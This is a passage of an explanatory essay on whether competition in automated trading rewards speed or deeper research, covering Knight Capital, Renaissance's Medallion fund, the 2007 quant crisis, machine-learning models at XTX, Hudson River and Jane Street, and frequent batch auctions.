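2. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
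3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code used the same flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.
5. On 1 August, the day the programme began, orders with the flag reached all eight servers. On the eighth they switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell when a customer's order was complete.
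6. While looking for the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then switched on Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million. In a later filing, Knight called the incident a "technology issue". Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them.

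Knight's loss had nothing to do with how well its trading rules predicted prices. The unused code cost nothing for nine years, so Knight had no financial reason to delete it. Speed then made the mistake far more expensive. After the loss, investors rescued Knight and Getco bought it. Market selection did eventually act, but it removed an entire firm because of a fault in one old function.

### Are there markets that only machines can see?

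Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* that tiny crashes were happening all the time. They searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for runs of at least ten price changes in the same direction that moved a price by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 a day across the market.

Many sudden price crashes and spikes lasted less than the roughly 650 milliseconds a chess grandmaster needs to notice a threat to the king. Johnson and colleagues concluded that at timescales below about a second, the market enters an all-machine phase with its own ecology. In their model, programs with very little time have few strategies available, so many of them use the same one and push the price in the same direction.

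The speed of a price move, however, is weak evidence about who caused it. A person who clicks once to sell more shares than the ten best bids can absorb will cause such a crash within a millisecond, even if no program reacts. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) traced about two-thirds of 5,140 similar events to a type of order that trades through several price levels at once on one exchange, without a check for better prices elsewhere. They blamed market rules and the splitting of trading among many exchanges.

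The evidence on HFT firms' own trading doesn't fit the model very well either. Boehmer and colleagues cite research on short periods of large price movements, in which HFT firms on the Nasdaq exchange supplied more offers to trade than they used up. In their Canadian data, many firms did crowd into a few strategies, as Johnson and colleagues assumed, but most shares were less volatile over short periods when the market-making firms behaved more alike. Boehmer and colleagues warn that this may not hold in a breakdown like the Flash Crash. Records of who traded with whom in that crash do show programs reacting to one another. No such records exist for most of the 18,520 spikes, so they could be a machine ecology or just a lot of large orders in thin markets.

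## Medallion, the statistical funds and the reward for slow research

Hudson River moved to slower trading after years of competing on speed. Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, has competed mainly through research for decades. Its Medallion fund is the strongest evidence that automated trading has rewarded strategic depth.

### Medallion's record

From 1988 to 2018, Medallion returned an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.1% after them, according to Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). The fund typically held a position for one day to two weeks, far longer than firms that competed on speed but not nearly as long as most investors. Its researchers all worked on one trading model, so one person's discovery could improve everybody's trades.

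The research was slow and sometimes went wrong. In the 1990s Robert Mercer and Peter Brown, who had come from IBM, developed a version of the system that put more money into strategies that worked and cut those that lost, so the software did some of the selection. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*, a review of Zuckerman's book, describes the team struggling for months to make money from shares. Then a young programmer noticed that one of half a million lines of code contained a fixed value for the S&P 500, where the program needed the index's current level.

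Compounding Medallion's yearly returns would turn the original $20 million into an absurd $78 trillion by the end of 2018, as Guo and Liu (2024) point out in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?* But Renaissance limited the fund's size and paid out much of the profit. If a fund starts each year with $100 and makes 50% two years in a row, its investors end up with $200, whereas reinvesting the first year's profit would have given them $225.

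Guo and Liu estimate that Medallion's compound return was 31.8% a year before fees. But their estimate assumes that investors earned nothing on the money they took out, so it keeps falling while the fund's size is fixed, even if the fund trades as well as before. The yearly returns are a better guide to how well Medallion traded. The table groups them by fund size, using figures Guo and Liu took from Zuckerman.

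| Years | Fund size at the start of each year | Average yearly return before fees | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2001 | $20 million, rising to $3.8 billion | 53% | $7 billion |
| 2002–2009 | About $5.2 billion | 81% | $34 billion |
| 2010–2018 | $9.5 billion to $10 billion | 72% | $64 billion |

Medallion's average return rose even as the fund became more than 200 times larger, although larger trades usually move prices more and reduce returns. Better research is the obvious explanation, but volatile markets also helped, since the fund's two best years were 2007 and 2008. The cap on the fund's size suggests that Renaissance eventually reached a limit, because it would have had little reason to keep handing money back if it could have earned 72% on $20 billion.

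Borrowing magnified the returns, which makes the predictions behind them look better than they were. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2014 that Renaissance had used options from two banks to hold as much as $20 of positions for each dollar of capital, when the usual limit for shares was $2. At $10 of positions per dollar, a 66% return on capital is a 6.6% gain on the positions, before borrowing costs.

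### Right 50.75% of the time

Zuckerman recounts that Mercer once told a friend the firm was right 50.75% of the time and that this was enough to make billions. Suppose each bet wins or loses $1,000. The average profit is 0.5075 × $1,000 − 0.4925 × $1,000, or $15 a bet. The expected total profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, but if the bets are independent, its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

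| Number of bets | Average profit | Standard deviation | Chance of making money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $15,000 | $32,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | $15 million | $1 million | Practically certain |

Trading costs can easily erase this edge. Suppose each bet is a $100,000 position in a $30 share whose price then moves up or down by 1%. The average profit of $15 is less than half a cent a share, so paying half of a one-cent spread would wipe it out. A firm with such a small edge has to study how to place its orders as carefully as it studies where prices are going.

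The bets also have to be independent. If a million bets come in blocks of 1,000, and the bets within each block win or lose together, the firm has effectively made only 1,000 bets, and it loses money about three times in ten.

In his remark, Mercer did not say whether the 50.75% allowed for trading costs or whether winning trades made more than losing trades lost. We also can't tell from a hit rate what sort of firm produced it, since Virtu, a firm known for speed, reported a similar 51% or 52%.

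### One survivor

Luck does not plausibly explain Medallion's record. The finance professor Bradford Cornell found that the fund had no losing year before fees in 31 years. A fund with an even chance of a loss each year would manage that about once in two billion attempts. Cornell told Institutional Investor, in *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, that he had "never seen anything like it". The returns were also not just the usual reward for holding risky shares, since the fund tended to do slightly better when the market fell, according to 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, a blog summary of Cornell's paper.

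Medallion's lesson about slow research in general is less clear, because nobody knows how many firms hired mathematicians, spent ten years on a model and closed. If many did, Medallion is a poor guide to what a new entrant could expect. Renaissance also keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the profit came from better predictions and how much from cheap execution, unusual data or borrowing.

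The closest thing to a control group for Medallion is Renaissance's other funds, which the firm opened to outside investors and designed to take more money and hold shares for longer. In Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*, Cornell calls their returns "relatively mundane". In 2020 Medallion gained 76% while Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha was down by a third, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance's Medallion Fund Surged 76% in 2020*. An older fund, Renaissance Institutional Equities, lost 16% in 2008 and 6% in 2009, when Medallion made 152% and 75% before fees.

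The outside funds were not always far behind. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives the Institutional Equities fund a gain of 21.5% for 2016, against 25% for Medallion after fees. The Medallion figure looks low, because the fund made 69% before fees that year. Still, the firm's extraordinary results came at horizons of a few days, and its results over long horizons were ordinary. Medallion is therefore strong evidence that offline research can pay, but no evidence that competition rewards looking further ahead.

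### August 2007

By 2007 many funds were choosing shares by statistical research. A typical fund bought shares that its model rated as cheap and sold short those it rated as expensive, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Because it held equal amounts on each side, a fall in the whole market would do it little harm. Yet in the week of 6 August several of these funds suffered the worst losses in their history, for reasons that most other investors could not see. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, whose own funds were among them, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", although the funds' risk models implied that even one such move was virtually impossible.

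Khandani and Lo could not see what the funds owned, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a very simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best. It lost 1.2% on the Tuesday, 2.8% on the Wednesday and 2.9% on the Thursday, then gained 5.9% on the Friday. A fund with $8 of positions for each dollar of capital would have lost a quarter of its money in three days, and would have missed the recovery if it closed its positions on Thursday evening.

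Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell in a hurry, perhaps because it had lost money elsewhere and its lenders wanted cash. Its selling pushed down the prices of the shares it owned, and buying back the shares it had sold short pushed their prices up. Other funds held many of the same positions, so they lost money too.

Borrowing then spread the damage. A fund with $1 of its own money might hold $4 of shares and $4 of short positions. If its shares fall by 3% and the shares it sold short rise by 3%, it loses 24 cents. It still has $8 of positions but only 76 cents of capital, a ratio of 10.5 to 1. To get back to its original 8 to 1, it must close about $1.92 of positions, nearly a quarter of the total, which pushes prices further against every fund with a similar portfolio. Traders in the selection theorem's coin market never have to close positions like this, so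 accurate beliefs are much safer there.

The Friday rebound fits this account well, since price falls caused by bad news about the companies would not have reversed so quickly. But the evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo inferred the sale from simulated portfolios and never identified the seller. In a follow-up study, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated portfolios based on five standard measures of value and found that losses had begun in July. They traced two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and a longer one from the market's opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. A simulated market-making strategy also lost money that week, though it made money before and after. They suspect that market makers withdrew from 8 August, leaving fewer buyers when the funds needed them.

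Funds that kept their research secret from one another ended up with the same positions because they had much the same price histories and company accounts, had read the same academic papers, and kept whatever had worked in the past. Good research can also make portfolios more alike. If two forecasts of a share's value each contain as much independent noise as information, their correlation is 0.5. If better research cuts the noise to a quarter, the correlation rises to 0.8.

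Competition had also made the funds more fragile. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, the strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. To keep its old returns, a fund had to borrow more. For years selection had favoured models that did well on their own, and a test on past prices cannot show how many rivals will want to sell the same shares tomorrow. A good model of rivals' holdings and debts would have helped a fund that week, but funds keep both secret. Survival depended largely on how much a fund had borrowed and whether it could wait until Friday. Medallion made 137% before fees in 2007.

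### When a quick answer spoils a careful one

Medallion's researchers looked for patterns in prices. Other investors do slow research on what a company is worth, and fast trading could reduce the reward for that research even if the fast traders know less about the company.

Dugast and Foucault (2017), in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness*, model this with two signals about the same news. A raw signal is available at once, and it is right with probability *θ* and otherwise noise. A processed signal arrives later, and its buyer learns from it whether the raw one was noise. The raw signal might come from a program that scans a company's filing for certain words, and the processed one from an analyst who works through the accounts.

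Suppose a share trades at $100 and the raw signal is to buy. If the signal is right, the share is worth $110. If the signal is noise, the share is equally likely to be worth $110 or $90, so it is worth $100 on average. Let *θ* be 80%.

- If nobody trades on the raw signal, the price is still $100 when the analyst finishes. The analyst makes $10 when the signal is right and does nothing when it is noise, for an average of $8.
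- If many programs trade on it first, they push the price up to $108. The analyst makes only $2 by buying when the signal is right, but makes $8 on average by selling when it is noise. The overall average is $3.20.

Early trading has cut the analyst's profit by more than half. With a *θ* of 30%, however, it raises the profit from $3 to $4.20, because the programs are usually wrong and the analyst profits by correcting them. The two effects balance at a *θ* of 50% in this simplified version. The cut-off is somewhat lower in Dugast and Foucault's full model, which also includes what investors pay for each signal.

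Quick signals therefore discourage slow research when they are fairly reliable. When such signals become cheaper, prices respond sooner but can become less accurate, because fewer people pay for careful analysis. Unreliable signals encourage slow research, because traders who check them can profit from the errors. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. US share prices dropped at once and recovered within three minutes, and anyone who had checked the story could have bought at the bottom.

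The model applies to careful research on news that a program can already partly interpret. An investor who discovers something that no quick signal covers loses nothing to the programs, at least until he or she starts to trade.

### Evidence from earnings announcements

Quarterly earnings provide a test because their announcement dates are known in advance. If investors do a lot of research beforehand, the price will already reflect much of the news. For example, if a share rises by 10% in the month up to and including the announcement, and four of those percentage points come before the announcement, the price reflected about 40% of the news early.

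Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, applied a measure of this kind to 54,879 stock-quarters (one company's shares over one quarter). The amount of early information was 9% to 13% lower for each additional standard deviation of algorithmic trading. In the example, the early share would fall from 40% to about 35% or 36%. Weller found the effect as much as a month before announcements.

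That is a moderate effect, and most of the early information remains. The usual objection is that algorithms may trade more in shares that few investors research anyway. The measure is also unreliable when a share's price barely changes over the month, because it divides one price change by another.

A US regulatory experiment helps answer the first objection. The SEC raised the tick, the smallest step between prices, from one cent to five for randomly chosen smaller companies. In *Tick Size Tolls*, Lee and Watts (2018) found that algorithmic trading fell on all four of their measures. Share prices before announcements then predicted the next earnings figures better, and more people looked up the companies' filings on the SEC's website. The shares also moved less closely with the market, as one would expect if investors were learning more about each company.

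Because the SEC chose the companies at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of heavily and lightly traded shares. But besides discouraging algorithms, a wider tick makes small trades more expensive and tends to gather more shares at each price, which may make it easier for someone with good information to buy a large number at once. Some of the extra research could be a response to that.

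Algorithmic trading may also affect the companies whose shares are traded. Managers sometimes learn from their share price whether investors think a project is worthwhile. In a doctoral thesis at Duke University, Yan (2019) found that where algorithmic trading was heavier, companies' investment responded less to their share price and their later performance was worse. Yan suggests that algorithms had crowded out research by others, leaving less information in the price for managers to learn from.

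### Studying companies or studying orders

Traders may study other traders' orders instead of companies. *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2019) models investors who divide a growing capacity for processing data between studying companies' future earnings and studying demand, meaning orders from people who trade for reasons unrelated to a company's value. A trader who sees that such orders have pushed a share up by $2 can sell and wait for the price to fall back. If the trader sees no such orders, the same rise probably means that someone has information about the company.

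The model goes through three phases as technology improves. At first nearly everyone studies companies, because few traders are informed and there is little to gain from telling them apart from the rest. In the second phase, studying demand becomes more rewarding as more people do it. Each trader who filters the noise out of prices trades on what others know, which makes prices more informative and so more worth filtering. In the third phase, crowding weakens this effect, and the two kinds of analysis grow in a fixed proportion.

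In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, prices keep becoming more informative even when investors do less original research on companies. This need not contradict Weller, who measured how much of one particular piece of news reached prices early. The model concerns how much the average trader knows in the long run, and it has no fast and slow traders. The historical evidence on prices in general is also mixed. Bai, Philippon and Savov, cited by Dugast and Foucault, found that prices had become more informative about companies in the S&P 500 and less informative across all US shares. They attribute the decline to a change in the kinds of company that list their shares, but cheaper raw signals could also have contributed.

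Studying orders instead of companies still takes strategic depth, because the trader needs a model of the other participants. A trader who studies a company may need only a long horizon and a good understanding of its business. Competition could therefore have rewarded skill at modelling other participants at the expense of a deep understanding of companies.

More data does not necessarily lead a firm to research more thoroughly, either. In Dugast and Foucault's *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (2025), quantitative fund managers search through possible predictors and stop when they find one that is precise enough. More data makes the best predictors more precise, but it can also lead managers to settle for less precise ones. When they do, the gap between the best and worst quantitative funds widens, and investors give these funds less money overall.

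## The turn to large machine-learning models

From about 2015, several leading trading firms began to compete on prediction as well as speed. By 2026 they were committing billions of dollars to computers that do most of their work before a program trades. This might mean that strategic depth had become profitable even in fast markets, or only that the firms had begun trying to outspend one another in a new area.

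### XTX and the ten-minute forecast

The mathematician Alex Gerko founded XTX Markets in London in 2015. According to Quartz, it became the only firm in the top ranks of currency trading that was not a global investment bank. *Currencies flow market-maker of the year*, an award article on Risk.net, reports that XTX had about 75 staff and came third in a survey by Euromoney magazine for electronic spot trading, the exchange of currencies at the current price. That put it ahead of Deutsche Bank, where Gerko and his co-chief executive, Zar Amrolia, had worked.

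XTX used large sets of data to estimate what a currency was worth and did not build microwave networks. Amrolia called it "not a latency-sensitive firm". It held its positions for more than ten minutes on average in the major currencies and for 20 minutes in emerging-market currencies, while many high-frequency firms get rid of a position as soon as they can.

Holding a position for longer makes a good forecast more valuable. Suppose a firm buys $10 million worth of euros from a client, and the euro typically moves by 0.5% in a day. If successive movements are independent, the typical move grows with the square root of time. Over ten minutes it is about 0.04%, or $4,200 on this position, and over ten milliseconds it is only $17. If the price rises or falls by the typical amount, a forecast that gets the direction right 52% of the time earns an average of $170 over ten minutes. Over ten milliseconds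 it earns less than a dollar, so a firm that sells that quickly has to make its money from the spread.

XTX's rise is good evidence that a firm could win a large share of a market without being the fastest. But XTX also avoided some of the platforms where speed mattered most. It was wary of trading where its models gave unexpected results, which can be a sign of latency arbitrage, and it campaigned for rules that would slow down the fastest traders.

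In Bloomberg's *Tiny Bank-Beating Trading Firm Doesn't Use Any Human Traders* (2016), Amrolia looked forward to testing a smart program against a faster but less sophisticated one, and the article names US markets as the main test. XTX Markets now forecasts the prices of more than 53,000 shares, bonds, currencies and other instruments. It has evidently survived in many more markets, but this does not show that its programs beat faster ones in direct competition.

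### Hudson River's model of the market

Hudson River Trading, which began in 2002, was by contrast already competing on speed when it turned to large models. According to Odd Lots' *How Hudson River Trading Actually Uses AI* (2025), a written summary of a Bloomberg podcast episode, its researchers used to think up features, numbers that might help predict a price, and combine them in a simple formula.

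One such feature is the imbalance of the order book. If traders want to buy 200 shares at the best bid and sell 300 at the best offer, the imbalance is (200 − 300)/500, or −0.2. If the price in past data later moved by an average of 0.4 cents times the imbalance, the formula would predict a fall of 0.08 cents.

The imbalance is the same whether those 300 shares have been on offer for a minute or a seller added most of them a millisecond ago. A neural network that takes in every order, cancellation and trade in sequence can detect the difference without a researcher thinking of it first. Hudson River trains its networks much as developers train language models, with market events in place of pieces of words.

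Hudson River Trading calls its models "foundation models for markets", after the large general models that AI companies adapt to many tasks. According to its job advert *AI Research Engineer, Pre-Training* (2026), they take in market data and other data, such as language, and predict the future state of the market. For predictions over minutes or hours, the most useful input is the exchanges' raw record of quotes and trades, according to Odd Lots. News and company filings matter more over several days. Jump Trading, a rival, has also adapted language models to turn text into live trading signals, according to its conference abstract *Domain-Adapted Agents for Quantitative Research at Scale*.

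The predictions are slightly better than chance. Odd Lots gives 50.1% as an illustration of how often a model might be right. At that rate, a firm making independent bets of equal size would need about a million of them before its expected profit was two standard deviations above zero, compared with about 18,000 at Medallion's reported 50.75%. Hudson River already traded often and cheaply enough to use such a small edge.

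It is unclear how much of the firm's trading the new models drive. Odd Lots describes the trading as entirely driven by them, while the job advert says "a significant fraction". The figures for data are even less consistent. *HRT Trains AI Models on Trading Data*, a newsletter item, puts the training data at more than 100 terabytes, covering over two decades and equivalent to trillions of the word pieces that language models train on. In *Scaling Deep Learning in Financial Markets*, a 2026 talk for the firm, Dunning mentions models that process petabytes every day, which would be many times that training set. The larger figure may count the same data each time a model uses it.

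### Rivals who train against the model

Hudson River Trading lists its rivals among the main difficulties of the work on its recruiting page, *Machine Learning at HRT*. The firm writes that they adapt to its behaviour and "train against our latest models".

A rival could do this without seeing any of Hudson River's code. Suppose one of the firm's models has learned that ten quick purchases of a share usually come before a one-cent rise, so it buys after the tenth. The exchange's data feed shows the purchases, though not who made them. A rival's model, trained on that feed, may learn to buy after the eighth and sell to whoever buys after the tenth. Hudson River still predicts the rise correctly but now pays more for its shares. Once its data includes enough of these trades, it can retrain the model to buy earlier or stop trading on the pattern.

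Each program in this example only fits its predictions to a market that the other has changed. Neither has to represent the other as an opponent or plan several moves ahead. This adaptation involves some strategic depth, because the predictions depend on how other participants behave, but it falls far short of the open-ended pursuit of goals that some writers on AI safety expect competition to favour.

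The New York trading firm Jane Street describes a related problem on its recruiting page *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*: its own trades change the data it is trying to model. A model trained on old records has learned how prices moved when the firm was trading differently. If the firm's purchases now push up the price, a strategy that looked profitable in a test on past data may lose money.

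These accounts agree with one another, and rivals probably do adapt. But firms write such pages to attract people who like hard problems. The pages give no examples of a rival training against a particular model, and no estimate of how quickly a model loses its advantage as a result.

### A large model and a fast chip

The largest models are too slow for the tightest races. The winners of the London races were typically ahead by 5 to 10 microseconds. Suppose a chip has 2,000 circuits that each perform 300 million multiplications a second, for a total of 600,000 per microsecond. A neural network needs roughly one multiplication for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to produce an answer. A network with 100,000 parameters would therefore take at least 0.17 microseconds, while one with a billion would take about 1,700.

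GPUs, the chips on which firms train most large models, are also slow to start work. They do a huge number of calculations at once, but starting a piece of work on one can take a couple of microseconds, and sometimes a millisecond. Sylvain Gugger, an engineer at Jane Street, gives these figures in *The Uncertain Art of Accelerating ML Models* (2024), an episode of the firm's podcast, Signals and Threads.

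Jane Street therefore uses different models for different deadlines. The blogger songkwwwwwww, in *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, summarises an interview that two of its managers gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

| Time to decide | Hardware | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 nanoseconds | FPGAs connected directly to the network cable | Very simple |
| Microseconds to milliseconds | A mixture of FPGAs, ordinary processors and GPUs | More complex as the deadline gets longer |
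| Hours, or by the end of the day | Large machines, which can be far from the exchange | Large and complex |

In the fastest case, the chip starts sending its order before it has received the whole message that prompted it. It can do this if the price comes near the beginning of the message. On a link that carries 10 billion bits a second, a 200-byte message takes 160 nanoseconds to arrive.

Firms publish very little about how fast their neural networks run. On an older recruiting page, Jane Street invites applicants to imagine "computing a forward pass in under a microsecond" (a forward pass is one run of a network from input to output). Dunning describes answers "at microsecond scale". Neither gives the network's size or the type of chip, so these figures can't serve as benchmarks.

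A trading firm can use a large model at this speed by running it beforehand and storing its estimates. Suppose a large model takes five milliseconds to estimate that a share of an S&P 500 fund is worth $500.02, and that this value rises by 10 cents for every point the futures gain. It passes both numbers to an FPGA. When a message arrives that the futures have gained 0.8 points, the chip adds 8 cents, gets $500.10, and buys from anyone still offering the fund at $500.08 or less. That takes one multiplication, one addition and one comparison. The large model can update its two numbers 200 times a second, and only the chip has to react faster than competitors.

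Engineers can also train a small network to imitate a large one, which makes it much faster but somewhat less accurate. In either case, training may take months, but a chip can evaluate the resulting formula in less than a microsecond.

According to Odd Lots, the race to shorten the wires is largely over, and firms now compete on how smart a decision they can make in a given time. Firms still need speed to compete, though. The interview with Jane Street's managers mentions that people measure the fibre cables beside the exchanges to the millimetre, a distance light travels through glass in about five trillionths of a second.

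### Billions for research computers

In April 2026 Jane Street committed to spend about $6 billion on computing from CoreWeave, a cloud company, and bought $1 billion of its shares at $109 each, according to CoreWeave (2026). The $6 billion is about 20 times the estimated cost of the straight cable between Chicago and New York. In September Bloomberg reported another Jane Street deal, worth roughly $13 billion, with the cloud company Crusoe, as McMurray notes in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*.

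Hudson River agreed in May to rent more than 1,000 systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *Lambda wins cloud deal with Hudson River Trading* (2026). In August it signed another multi-year deal, which CoreWeave's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform* (2026) values only as "multi-billion dollar". XTX, by contrast, owns its machines. XTX Markets' *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Market Making* (2026), a set of slides on the Bank of Canada's website, reports that the firm has tens of thousands of GPUs and plans to invest more than €1 billion in a data centre complex in Finland.

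Most of this capacity is for offline research. Hudson River uses the rented machines to train models and simulate trading strategies, according to its supplier, Lambda (2026). In Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*, Ron Minsky, who helps run technology at Jane Street, says much of the value of the CoreWeave deal comes from letting researchers try very different designs and get results sooner. Models also go stale as markets change, so Jane Street uses spare capacity to retrain them.

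This is what one would expect if live rules had stayed quick while offline research grew deeper. The fastest firm in Stockholm reacted in about 10 microseconds in 2014, and Jane Street's quickest chips now need less than a tenth of a microsecond. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Stockholm figure includes time spent in cables and in the exchange's systems. But response times have clearly not lengthened to accommodate larger models. The firms have added hardware for slow research while keeping the hardware they use for fast decisions.

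It is harder to tell whether the research has improved their trading. Financial data are so noisy that more computing power can make a firm's problems worse. XTX warns in its slides that AI can learn anything, "including pure noise". If a firm tests a million useless patterns, about 23,000 will look profitable by at least two standard deviations. A second test on new data would leave about 500, and a third about 12. A firm with more computers can test more patterns, but it needs more fresh data and more discipline to discard the false ones.

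High profits may also lead firms to buy more computing power, rather than the other way around. Jane Street signed with CoreWeave after a record year, and a rich firm can afford computers that add little to its profit. It became a part-owner of CoreWeave at the same time, so the arrangement was partly an investment in AI. Better forecasts would not necessarily raise profits either. If every firm doubles its computing power, all of them may predict more accurately without any gaining on the others, just as none gained when they all bought faster links. XTX expects diminishing returns from bigger models and more data, and expects margins to shrink further as a result.

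The cost affects who can compete. XTX argues that computing power is becoming a massive barrier to entry, that the number of market makers will probably fall, and that a market dependent on very few of them could be fragile. XTX has an interest in persuading potential rivals that they are too late, but Odd Lots also describes the initial engineering as immense. If they are right, competition will increasingly favour firms that are already rich, and a newcomer with a better idea may never get to test it at the necessary scale.

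### Longer bets and a $15 billion loss

Some of these firms now also hold positions for much longer. Hudson River, which had begun holding shares for days, can use its shorter-term models to decide when to buy them, according to Odd Lots. Jane Street told its debt investors that it had begun to make longer bets like those of a hedge fund, according to 金融界's *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

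A longer horizon counts as strategic depth, but firms may adopt one because fast trading earns less per dollar as they put more capital into it. Medallion dealt with the same limit by paying out its surplus profits. Jane Street's investments outside fast trading included stakes in CoreWeave and in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and money in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet on AI shares.

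In July 2026 those shares fell sharply. Situational Awareness lost 67% that month, according to the Wall Street Journal report cited by Butcher in *24-year-old hedge fund genius still seeking older soul mate*. Its lenders demanded more cash, and it sold a large part of its portfolio to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund. Jane Street lost about $15 billion, as Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) report in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade*. Part of the loss came from its stake in Situational Awareness and part from bets on Asian shares.

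The bets were also less varied than they might have seemed. According to a Reuters account of an internal Jane Street memo, cited in the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*, most of the losses came from trades that had done very well in the second quarter, including Asian shares with no connection to AI. Statistical funds had also discovered in August 2007 that positions that had gained together could lose money together.

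Meanwhile, Turner Batty, a partner at Jane Street, wrote in an internal note that the firm had kept improving its short-horizon strategies and that this trading "seems more profitable than ever". Jane Street was selling $14.6 billion of bonds around then, so it had reason to sound confident. But the remark fits the other figures Doherty and colleagues report. Despite the loss in July, the firm had taken in more than $40 billion of net trading revenue for the year by mid-August, more than in all of 2025.

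July 2026 is therefore poor evidence that neural networks fail in a crisis, since the known causes of the loss were large investments and bets on the direction of share prices. One month is also too short to show that long horizons don't pay, and Jane Street was still ahead overall on its investment in Situational Awareness. But the month does count against the idea that competition had moved the reward from short horizons to long ones, because the short-horizon business made steadier money, as far as outsiders can tell.

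The firm's revenue for 2025 is just as hard to interpret. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports that Jane Street took in $39.6 billion from trading that year, a Wall Street record and 11% more than JPMorgan Chase, with only 3,500 employees. It also reports that rising valuations of the firm's stakes in private companies lifted its profits. Doherty and colleagues confirm that the $39.6 billion includes gains on long-term investments, but neither article separates those gains from the rest.

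Gains of that kind don't depend on how well a trading program works. The rest of the revenue depends partly on that, but also on how much capital the firm had and how busy the markets were.

Jane Street's ten years or so without a losing month are better evidence of skill, because one lucky investment could not have produced them. Even that record, like Virtu's single losing day in 1,238, was little guide to how large a rare loss could be. Jane Street's July loss equaled 38% of its trading revenue for 2025.

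### Who chooses the strategies

Neural networks now do work that researchers used to do by hand, such as finding useful features. People still decide what the networks should predict and what to do with the answers. In Signals and Threads' *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), In Young Cho, who leads much of Jane Street's machine-learning research, explains the process with the example of a pension fund that regularly has to adjust its holdings:

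1. Researchers explore the problem. They look up the fund's quarterly filings to see what it owns and how often its holdings change.
2. They form a hypothesis, for instance that most of the fund's trades barely affect prices but that trades in one unusual holding move them a lot. Then they collect the dates, times and sizes of past trades and clean the data.
3. They choose what to predict and which inputs to use, and fit a model. For a handful of trades this might be a simple linear formula, because a neural network would overfit. Larger and more complicated data may justify a network.
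4. They turn the predictions into a trading system and check that it makes the trades they intended.

The first two steps require a good deal of strategic depth. A market maker can safely offer a better price if it knows the buyer is a pension fund making a routine adjustment. In Cho's example, people work this out from filings and partly from their dealings with the client.

People also restrict what the programs can do. At Hudson River, no neural network sends orders directly to an exchange, according to Odd Lots. A model proposes trades, and separate software, which people have audited, checks the risks before any order goes out. The firm had the collapse of Knight Capital in mind. These checks take some time, so the firm evidently accepts slightly slower trading to reduce the chance of a disaster.

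Amrolia said that people made no trading decisions at XTX, but staff had to decide whether the firm should be in the market at all when the pound suddenly plunged in October 2016. The pound fell by as much as 6.1%, and XTX's risk controls stopped its trading. According to Bloomberg, an employee saw the alerts and consulted senior colleagues, and they soon restarted the algorithms that set the firm's prices.

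Jane Street's managers made a similar point in their interview with Patel. They said that models work well in normal conditions, but that human traders are better at handling sudden upheavals, which are also the most profitable days for a market maker. They said that getting more GPUs was a matter of money and logistics, and that the real limit on growth was hiring and training good people. Both managers were speaking partly to potential recruits, so they had a reason to stress the value of people. But Jane Street still employed 3,500 people in a year when it could have bought almost any computer it wanted.

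## Markets that changed the rules on speed

Jane Street needs its fastest chips because most exchanges serve whoever arrives first. A few markets have tried other rules, so we can check whether speed wins under any rules or only because exchanges reward it.

### Competing on price

Budish wants exchanges to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, then fill them together at the single price that balances supply and demand. Most exchanges already open the day with such an auction, according to Chicago Booth Review (2013).

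Return to the out-of-date offer at $1.53 for shares now worth about $1.60, which gives the first buyer seven cents a share in a continuous market. Suppose a slow investor has 100 shares on offer. In a batch auction, three bots might see the news during the same interval and each bid for all of them:

| Bot | Time to respond | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 microseconds | $1.56 |
| B | 40 microseconds | $1.58 |
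| C | 900 microseconds | $1.59 |

The shares go to C, the slowest. At $1.58 both B and C would want them, so the price has to be $1.59. C makes one cent a share, and the investor gets six cents more than the asking price.

If all three bots had the exact value of the shares, $1.60, they would bid the price up to it and none of them would make a profit. When they have to estimate the value, a bot can profit from a better estimate and from a rough model of its rivals. The highest bidder is often the one that overestimated the most, and a bot that doesn't account for this will win too many auctions at a loss.

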